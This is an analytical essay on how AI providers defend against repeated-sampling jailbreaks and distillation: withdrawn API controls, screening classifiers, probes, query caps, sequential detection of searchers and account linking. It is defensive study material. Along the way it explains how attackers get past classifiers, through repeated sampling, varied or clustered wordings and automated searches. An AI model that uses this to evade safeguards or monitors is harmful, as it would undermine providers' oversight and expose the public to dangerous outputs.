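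When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the API can name the category, such as cybersecurity or biology. Developers need this to explain the failure or send the request to another model, especially since harmless work can trigger a block. An attacker learns which kind of rule stopped the attempt, but gets no score showing how close the attempt came to passing.

The category can also affect the price. Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests in some categories, including biology, even when it blocks them before the model writes anything. It chose categories in which it measures few false alarms, so that honest users rarely pay for requests blocked by mistake. It still doesn't charge for requests blocked at this stage in other categories, including cybersecurity.

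### What providers have withdrawn

Anthropic has removed several of these controls over the past year or so. The changes are easiest to follow in its Sonnet models:

| Model | Change sampling settings | Prefill the answer | Force tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | yes, with limits | yes | yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | no | yes |
| Sonnet 5 | no | no | yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 | no | no | no |

Anthropic told developers moving to Sonnet 4.5 from an older model that a request could set temperature or top-p, but not both. It blocked changes to the sampling settings on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists all three restrictions for Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Class* page, a Ruby reference, models released after Opus 4.6 don't support setting the temperature, which would include Fable 5.2. The page's list of request settings doesn't include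 a seed or a number of answers.

Users have also lost some control over reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers could turn thinking off on Opus 5, but on Opus 5.5 they can only adjust how much the model thinks. This could affect refusals, since Conley and Chang found that multi-turn attacks on a Grok model succeeded far less often with reasoning on. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for Opus 5.5.

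Anthropic's guides give replacements for the sampling settings and prefilling but don't explain why Anthropic removed them. For Sonnet 5, the *migration guide* advises developers to steer the model through the prompt instead. Calling these changes a defence against jailbreaks would be a guess, and simpler explanations are possible. According to the release notes, changed sampling settings can interfere with the text watermark on one older model, but the notes don't link this to the removal.

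Removing the temperature setting does little to limit repeated sampling, because Claude's default was already 1, the temperature that Hughes and colleagues used for their main results. The change most hurts users who wanted less randomness. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asked how to replace temperature 0 for work that needed nearly repeatable output, and complained that there had been no transition period. Removing prefilling matters more to an attacker, because it takes away a direct way to raise p.

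OpenAI and Google have imposed or recommended similar limits. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it fixed the temperature and the number of answers at 1 and didn't return log-probabilities. In 2025, Google's Gemini API had settings for seeds, several answers and log-probabilities, although support varied by model. In its November 2025 guide to Gemini 3, Google let users change the temperature but strongly recommended the default of 1, saying that lower temperatures could make the model repeat itself or do worse on difficult problems. Both companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may accept different settings.

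## Screening every request and answer

Limits on API controls make a search less efficient, but any harmful answer the model writes still reaches the attacker. Providers can intercept these answers with a screening classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that checks each request before the main model answers and checks the answer as it is generated. The classifier scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the provider's system blocks anything above a set threshold. An attempt then succeeds only if the main model complies and the classifier flags neither the request nor the answer.

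Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text. In Anthropic's system, a single flag blocks the rest of the answer, though the user may already have read the first part. Holding back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it would prevent this, but users would wait longer for every answer.

Instead of refusing a blocked request, the provider can pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

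### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more legitimate work. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, 100 of them from people seeking to cause serious harm. A low threshold might catch 95 of those and wrongly block 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000 requests. A higher one might catch 80 and wrongly block 0.05%, or about 500. Even with the higher threshold, 86% of the blocked requests are legitimate, because harmful requests are rare.

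Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifiers block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, even if it is probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that, because of the margin, a minor jailbreak may get an answer to a borderline request without reaching anything dangerous.

A better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful content through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a possible example. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. It then rewrote the rules that define harmful biology, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were passed to a weaker model after the change. Anthropic says the new classifier still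 generally catches harmful requests, but it published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one misses more.

### What a second barrier does to p

If the classifier misses a share m of harmful answers, and its misses are independent of everything else, the per-attempt probability falls from p to pm. The chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − pm)^N

For p = 0.01 and m = 0.05, pm is 0.0005:

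| Attempts (N) | Model alone | Model and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 39.4% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 99.3% |

The average number of attempts needed to succeed rises from 100 to 2,000. This helps a lot against someone who can make 100 attempts, but someone who can make 10,000 will still almost certainly succeed. To limit that person's chance of success to 5%, the classifier could miss no more than about one in 1,950 harmful answers.

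In practice, misses aren't independent. A classifier learns from examples, so it tends to miss the kinds of harmful text that its examples don't cover. Suppose it checks only requests, always gives the same verdict on the same wording, and passes one harmful wording in 20. Its average miss rate is still 5%. But an attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 10,000 times has only a 5% chance of success, because the classifier blocks 19 wordings in 20 every time. An attacker who picks a new wording for every attempt again has a 99.3% chance.

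Clustering can also help the attacker. One wording in 20 always passes the classifier, and an attacker who repeats it needs 100 attempts on average instead of 2,000.

Screening answers is different because the main model writes a new answer on each attempt. Even if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, repeating a request gives it new text and another chance to miss a harmful answer. Repetition helps the attacker less when every harmful answer to the request contains obvious signs of danger, because the classifier may then catch nearly all of them.

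The main model and the classifier can also share weaknesses. Unusual wording that leads the model to comply may also be unfamiliar to the classifier. A developer who measures m on plainly worded harmful text would then underestimate how often the classifier misses answers that jailbreaks produce.

Adding another classifier helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful answers independently, only 0.25% get past both, but if they miss the same answers, the second catches nothing more.

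### When the verdict changes between attempts

Some defences instruct the main model, rather than a separate classifier, to judge a request and then answer or refuse in the same output. The model samples this judgement like the rest of its text, so repeating the request can change the judgement.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, compared a self-check of this kind with a separate classifier whose verdict on a given request is fixed. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and then repeated the test with the main model at temperature 0. The results for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, were:

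| Defence | Attempts stopped | Requests with a success | Requests with a success, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 99.8% | 12 | 0 |
| Separate classifier | 95.6% | 10 | 9 |

The self-check failed about one-twentieth as often as the separate classifier on single attempts, but the two defences did about equally well over 100 attempts at each request. The self-check failed on roughly 20 of the 10,000 attempts, spread over 12 requests, with an average of fewer than two failures each. The classifier failed on about 440 attempts, all on the same 10 requests. If every request had been equally easy to get past the defences, at least one attempt would have succeeded on 18 requests with the self-check and 99 with the classifier.

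Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model's answers repeatable as well as its judgements, so some drop in successes was likely with any defence. With no defence, the number of requests with at least one success fell from 97 to 74. With the self-check, it fell from 12 to none, a much larger proportional drop, which suggests that most of the self-check's failures came from sampling the judgement repeatedly. On each of the three smaller models they tested, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the randomness helped the self-check significantly more than it helped a defence that asks a separate model at temperature 0. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the difference could have been chance.

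They recommend screening with a separate, deterministic call. This mainly protects against repeating a request unchanged. They found that a fixed classifier failed on several times as many requests when the wording varied between attempts. They didn't measure how much delay a separate call adds or how many legitimate requests it blocks. Their count of successful attacks includes harmful answers of little use. In a related run on Gemma, the self-check failed on 15 requests, but the model gave specific, usable help on only one.

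### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has the best-documented screening system on a commercial model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, named after its "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. Under these rules, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples for training two classifiers, one to read requests and one to read answers.

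Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, a miss rate of about 5%, as in the worked example. These classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In a public contest, one person found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

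Later testing showed that attackers could get past the two separate classifiers with exchanges whose harmful meaning was clear only when the request and answer were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, the "exchange classifier", that reads each answer together with its request. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so the researchers looked for ways to use it less often.

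Their solution has two stages. The first is a probe, which is a weighted sum of the main model's internal signals, converted into a harm score. The model computes those signals anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

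The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first stage because that stage doesn't refuse anything itself. In a month of tests on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Training the probe was difficult because each example had one label for the whole exchange, while many harmful exchanges start harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the parts of each exchange that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word wouldn't stop an answer. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than another small classifier's did, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone.

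Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each design to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Traffic refused | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities |
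|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The system would add about 1% to computing costs on Opus 4 traffic.

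The final design clearly saves computing, but the improvement in security is less certain. If it were no more secure than the two-stage version without a probe, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even if it were no more secure than the old design, the chance would have been about 12%. The rounds also used different main models, and some used different questions and rewards.

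The fall in false refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the old design in the table. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

These tests also don't measure repeated sampling for a single answer. Someone who wants one dangerous answer doesn't need a strategy that works on six questions out of eight, so single harmful answers may be much more common than high-risk vulnerabilities. But some answers that get past the screening are less accurate than the model's usual answers. When the researchers applied two disguises that attackers had used, Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

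Expert testers outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an automated search had got past classifiers deployed by both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Fable 5's classifiers are broader than those in these experiments. Anthropic reports that a public contest with over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, but that UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

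### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also screens in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage is a fast classifier that checks for sensitive subjects, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. A subject is probably easier to recognise than intent, but a subject filter sends more legitimate work to the second stage.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals. According to the security company NeuralTrust's summary of OpenAI's documentation, if the signals suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block or resume it.

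OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from better detection and how much from a stricter threshold without knowing how much of the blocked activity was really harmful. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't help separate the two, because OpenAI ran them with its production classifiers switched off.

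Google has been more open in its published work about where screening that uses little compute fails. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes were effective and needed little compute, but those trained on short texts failed on long ones. The researchers didn't fully solve how to detect jailbreaks or harm that develops over several messages.

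Such failures matter most when a probe is the first of two stages, because the second stage never checks what the first one passes. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful answers and the second misses m₂ of those it receives, the total miss rate is

m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

If m₁ is 5%, m is 5% even with a perfect second stage, so a developer sets the first threshold low and accepts many false alarms there.

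### The cost to legitimate users

The figure of 0.05% of traffic refused comes from a system aimed narrowly at weapons. Fable 5's classifiers at launch covered most of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and they triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Blocks also fall unevenly across users, so a virologist may be blocked throughout the day while a novelist may never be.

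Screening can block harmless science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science exam questions, fell from 93.2% to 55.6% in a test affected by its safeguards. If the test counted every blocked question as wrong, and the model would have answered those questions as accurately as the rest, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the set.

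The August update helped patients, students and doctors more than researchers. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Security work has a similar problem, because testing a system's defences involves many of the same steps as attacking it. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break into its own systems. This work is legitimate because the company has given permission, but a classifier can't verify that from the text. The classifiers also block a large share of lower-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic relaxed part of this restriction with Fable 5.1 by allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities.

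How much a model helps can depend heavily on who is asking. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards completed 1.5% of requests in a test of advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for approved users, completed 95.0%. Part of that gap may come from GPT-5.6-Cyber's special training.

Fixing one jailbreak can create new false alarms. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

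Repeated attempts can still get past screening that blocks 99% of them, although Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives a lower score to those that need skilled prompting and many retries. This makes sense when a person does the work, but a script can repeat a prompt with almost no effort.

OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A block halfway through an answer can be worse than an immediate refusal, because it may leave a programmer with half a file of code.

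Users can't work around a block they don't know about. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards it applied to some Fable 5 requests outside cybersecurity and biology. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that hiding them had let it release the model sooner with few false alarms. It then called this the wrong trade-off, apologised and made the blocks visible.

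## Query limits and detecting a series of attempts

A screening classifier checks one attempt at a time, so someone with thousands of attempts can keep trying until it makes a mistake. Providers can also limit how many attempts a customer gets, or detect from a series of attempts that the customer is searching for one that gets through.

### What a cap buys

A cap on attempts works best on the hardest requests. If p is one in a million, the chance of success is close to pN, so lowering the cap from 10,000 attempts to 100 cuts the chance from 1% to 0.01%. On easier requests, the same hundredfold cut achieves much less:

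| p | Chance with 10,000 attempts | Chance with 100 attempts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 100-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 64-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% | 11-fold |
| 1 in 100 | about 100% | 63.4% | 1.6-fold |
| 1 in 10 | about 100% | 99.997% | almost none |

A real set of requests mixes easy and hard ones. In the Beta example with α = 0.4, from a simulation by Feng and colleagues, the lower cap reduces the success rate only from 95.8% to 73.6%. Nearly all the benefit comes from requests with p between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Requests above that range usually succeed within 100 attempts, and those below it usually fail even after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues measured a similar drop on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 78% to 41%.

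If safety training also cut every p in the Beta example to a tenth, a cap of 100 would lower the success rate to about 40%.

### What to count

Providers commonly limit requests per minute, mainly to share computing capacity among customers. These limits only delay a search. At ten requests a minute, 10,000 attempts take less than 17 hours.

A cap on an account's total requests limits N, but legitimate customers also need many requests. A company that sorts its e-mail with a language model may send thousands an hour, and a cap high enough for this company is also high enough for a search. The provider can set a much lower cap if it counts only requests on a sensitive subject, such as dangerous pathogens, or only those that a classifier blocks. The e-mail company will rarely reach such a cap, but a virologist might reach it in a single morning.

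Limits per account also work as intended only if each person has one account. A provider can enforce a limit per person by asking for an identity document, which is harder to obtain in quantity than an e-mail address. But this shuts out people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, so it makes more sense for sensitive uses than for all uses.

Price is also a limit, but a weak one. At Fable 5.2's prices, a 100-token request with a 100-token refusal costs about half a cent, ignoring any tokens the model uses for thinking. Ten thousand refused requests would cost $48. Finding an answer with a p of one in a million would cost about $4,800 on average, which many individuals couldn't afford but a criminal group could. A provider that raised its prices enough to deter such a group would lose most of its honest customers first.

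Closing accounts raises the price only for searchers. Suppose a new account costs a searcher $5 and lasts for 100 attempts before the provider closes it. That adds 5 cents to every attempt, about ten times the cost of the tokens. If p is one in 1,000, the average search would cost an extra $50, and if p is one in a million, an extra $50,000. If the provider could close the account after four attempts, the extra cost would be 25 times higher. How soon the provider can close an account depends on how quickly it can tell a searcher from an honest customer.

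### The trail of a search

Almost every attempt in a search for a rare answer fails. The search therefore produces a long run of refusals, usually to very similar requests, whereas most people rarely see a refusal.

A sequential test turns this difference into a running measure of suspicion. Take some invented rates. The model refuses 0.5% of an ordinary user's requests and 95% of a searcher's, and one account in a million belongs to a searcher. Each refusal is then 0.95/0.005 = 190 times as likely from a searcher as from an ordinary user, so it multiplies the odds that the account belongs to a searcher by 190. Each answered request multiplies them by 0.05/0.995, or about one twentieth. Starting from odds of one in a million, a run of refusals gives:

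| Refusals in a row | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the account is a searcher's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 36,100 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 6.9 million | 87% |
| 4 | 1.3 billion | 99.9% |

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how long such a test takes. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applies the result to weekly traffic, but it works equally well for single requests:

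average number of requests ≈ log(1/α) / D

Here α is the chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary account, and D is the KL divergence between the two kinds of behaviour, which is the average evidence that one of the searcher's requests provides:

D = 0.95 × log(0.95/0.005) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.995) ≈ 4.8 nats

If the provider accepts one false alarm per 100 million ordinary accounts, log(1/α) is 18.4, and the test needs about four requests. D is smaller when a searcher's requests look more like those of ordinary accounts. Halving D doubles the time to detection, but the test eventually detects any difference above zero.

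The provider has to keep testing each account because its owner or purpose can change, and this gives ordinary users more chances to trigger the alarm. Over 1,000 requests each, about 124 in a million ordinary accounts would have three refusals in a row by chance, and fewer than one in a million would have four. Under these assumptions, three refusals in a row are too few to justify an alarm, but four or five are enough.

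If a provider acted after four refusals, it would in effect cap attempts at four, and honest customers would almost never reach that cap. In the Beta example, this would cut the success rate to 25%, compared with 73.6% for a cap of 100. The remaining successes come from easy requests, because someone who succeeds on the first or second try leaves no run of refusals to detect. About half of Franco's successful tree searches against the Fable models worked in the first round.

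### Refusals that come in bunches

The calculation for ordinary users includes a factor of 0.005 for each refusal. This is correct only if one refusal doesn't make the next more likely, but for some honest customers it does.

A security researcher who tests a company's defences asks about break-ins all day, and the model may refuse half of these requests. A badly written program may react to a refusal by sending the same request again, hundreds of times, until someone notices. Suppose each of these describes 100 accounts in a million. The table shows how many accounts would start with four straight refusals:

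| Kind of account | Accounts per million | Accounts with four refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary user | nearly all | 0.0006 |
| Security researcher | 100 | 6 |
| Broken program | 100 | 100 |

About one in 130 flagged accounts now belongs to a searcher. When the test assumed independence, the probability that a flagged account belonged to a searcher was 99.9%, so a provider that relied on that figure would suspend more than a hundred honest customers for every searcher it caught.

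Waiting for more evidence helps a provider distinguish researchers from searchers, because the model refuses about half of researchers' requests and 95% of searchers'. About 19 requests are enough to tell the two apart with 99% confidence. But waiting also gives a searcher more attempts, and in the Beta example 20 attempts succeed on 52% of requests, compared with 25% for four attempts. Waiting doesn't help with the broken program, because it is refused 100% of the time and so looks more like a searcher than actual searchers do.

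To tell these cases apart, the monitor usually needs the content of the requests. A stuck program that keeps sending the same borderline medical question is easy to distinguish from a person trying fifty ways to ask for a nerve agent. The researcher is harder to distinguish from an attacker, because a request to attack a client's server may read exactly like a request to attack a stranger's.

Khilar proves a limit for cases like this. If honest customers who behave exactly like the attackers appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, no test can catch more than α/π of the attacks. If these lookalikes appear in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in one week in a hundred, the limit is 10%. To catch more without accepting more false alarms, the provider needs new information, such as proof that the researcher has the client's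 permission.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first built monitors of this kind for image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. An attacker can keep making small changes to a picture, checking the classifier's output each time, until it makes a mistake. From 2018, researchers proposed defences that flag a user whose new image is too similar to earlier ones. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) explains why this is harder to apply to language models. Only attackers sent an image classifier many similar pictures, but honest users often send a language model similar requests, such as thousands of invoices in the same template. A monitor therefore also has to judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful. The paper concludes that grouping requests won't stop an attacker who adapts to the defence.

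A stateful defence stores information from earlier requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version for single users. They gave each simulated user a history of 10 to 400 requests, kept the 30 that a classifier scored as most harmful, and asked a language model whether those 30 together suggested misuse.

The study measured the monitor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random misuser above a random honest user. When Llama 3 70B read users' histories instead of single requests, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Even 0.86 is too low for automatic suspensions when nearly everyone is honest, and the monitor's false positives rose sharply when only a small share of a misuser's requests were harmful. Repeated requests for one forbidden answer should be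 easier to detect than the misuse in this study, where people split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to many accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and places it in a cluster with similar requests from all users. When a cluster collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. Comparing each request with a few cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier request, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

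They hid attacks on practice security tasks among harmless conversations and compared the monitor with one that reads each conversation separately:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustered | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustered | 65.8% | 1.47% |

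To catch 85% of the attacks at the 100-to-1 ratio, the clustered monitor refused 4.30% of harmless conversations and the separate one 9.01%. Clustering helps, but these false-positive rates are still high. In a million harmless conversations, even a rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 wrongful refusals. Clustering's advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and real attacks are probably far rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

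The most relevant result for repeated sampling came from a two-month exercise in which six testers launched more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, since the testers tended to try variants of the same attack under different IDs. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. Brown and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for jailbreaks alone.

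False alarms also build up when a monitor checks a long session many times. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its final thresholds on whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt honest work. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless passages and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt 39% of harmless sessions of 50 passages.

### One campaign, many accounts

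The largest known campaigns against closed models have aimed at distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

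That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have slowed the heaviest accounts but might not have affected most of the campaign. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Later reports describe larger numbers. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of another such campaign. The US NSA has since issued an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to CyberScoop, the advisory describes systems that route millions of requests to American models across different accounts and platforms.

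None of these reports says that the companies searched for harmful answers. Distillation involves collecting many ordinary answers, unlike a search, which collects refusals until it finds one forbidden answer. But the campaigns show how many queries an organisation can send despite per-account rules. Even at a p of one in a million, 16 million independent attempts at a request would produce an average of 16 harmful answers.

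Khilar tested whether a provider could spot such a campaign from the requests alone, without payment or network data. The monitor summarises the subjects each account asks about and looks for a group of accounts whose subjects skew the same way more strongly than any group's did in earlier weeks. Khilar added campaigns to real chat traffic, each with 50 accounts sending about 1,640 requests a week in total, or about 33 per account. Monitors that checked accounts individually caught almost none of the campaigns. The group monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

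These results make the method look better than it is, because the campaign's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts tested. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable detector. A campaign of 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 active accounts would make up only 0.05%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. In one experiment, the monitor raised no false alarms in 960 samples, but the samples came from just 24 weeks and weren't independent. Twenty-four weeks without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 12%, by the calculation used for a clean safety test.

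Honest groups can also look like a campaign. Groups that used three or ten accounts to run a set of school maths problems through the model, as a customer might to measure its quality, triggered the monitor in about 80% of weeks. A campaign that passes on real people's requests may produce the same traffic as real customers, in which case the provider can't detect it from the requests alone.

Account linking is more useful. Providers can compare payment methods, network addresses and timing across accounts. Anthropic says it identified the three companies largely in this way, with help from partners who had seen the same activity. Khilar found that account linking works well when combined with comparing the requests themselves. When the monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could identify 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts from the similarity of their requests. That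 result is optimistic because Khilar chose the threshold using the test data and told the monitor the campaign's size.

Linking can also group unrelated people by mistake. Students at one university may share a network address and ask similar questions in the week before a deadline. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) stresses that accounts are not the same as actors, and that a cluster of requests may come from one group working together or from several independent people.

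Resale also breaks the connection between accounts and people, because one reseller's account carries requests from many customers whom the provider doesn't know. Verifying the reseller doesn't identify those customers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to easily available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". No provider can limit attempts against an open model that runs on the attacker's own machine.

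Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. A 99% cut would leave 280,000 answers from a campaign of 28 million. That may be too few to copy a model well, but it is still 28 times the most attempts Hughes and colleagues allowed for one request.

### What to do about a suspicious account

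A provider doesn't have to choose between ignoring an account and closing it. Let q be the probability that the account belongs to a searcher, b the harm that a response would prevent if it does, and c the harm the response would do to an honest customer. The response is worthwhile if

q × b > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (b + c)

A short delay does an honest customer little harm. If c is 1 and b is 200, the provider should impose the delay once q exceeds 0.5%. For suspension, c might be 500 and b 1,000, so q would have to exceed one third. In the example with researchers and broken programs, q is about 0.8% after four refusals, which is high enough to justify slowing the account down but far too low to justify suspending it.

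Slowing an account to one request a minute would stretch 10,000 attempts from hours to a week, giving the provider time to investigate. Stricter screening can slow a search further by increasing the number of attempts it needs. In the earlier example, where the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, a searcher needs 2,000 attempts on average. If a lower blocking threshold for suspicious accounts cut the misses to 1%, that average would rise to 10,000. The lower threshold would also block more legitimate work, but only for the roughly 107 accounts per million that the test has flagged.

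People can then review the worst cases. On a service with 100 million accounts, the same test would flag about 10,700. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,800 hours, so the provider would need dozens of reviewers or a better first filter. Reviewing a whole cluster at once uses their time better than reviewing its accounts one by one, and suspending the linked accounts together leaves a campaign with fewer accounts to continue from.

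Identity checks help most with sensitive uses. If security researchers prove who they are and whom they work for, the provider can compare their activity with that of other researchers and stop treating each refusal as a sign of misuse. OpenAI already reserves its most permissive cybersecurity model for approved users. But Anthropic says that the distillers' fraudulent accounts most often came through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Providers therefore still need to monitor verified accounts, but against a different baseline.

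The provider can also learn from a search that succeeds. The harmful answer got past the classifiers, so it is hard to find among millions of others, but the provider can use the run of refusals before it to locate it. When a customer has a thousand variations of one request refused, then gets a long answer and stops asking, a slower and more accurate classifier needs to check only that answer. If this classifier finds the answer harmful, the provider can write variations of the successful prompt, train the screening classifier on them and test the new version on ordinary traffic.

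How much a quick update helps depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose a prompt works 15% of the time and someone needs answers to 100 harmful questions, which would take about 670 attempts. If the provider blocks the technique after the first success, the attacker gets only one answer, and anyone who learned the technique from them gets none. But if the attacker needed only one answer, the update comes too late. An update can also cause new false alarms, as Anthropic's fix for the technique reported by Amazon's researchers did.

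### Privacy, stored data and wrongful bans

To detect a series of attempts, a provider has to keep some information about every customer, even though most have done nothing wrong. People put medical details, legal problems and business plans into their requests, and some companies buy access on condition that the provider doesn't store what they send.

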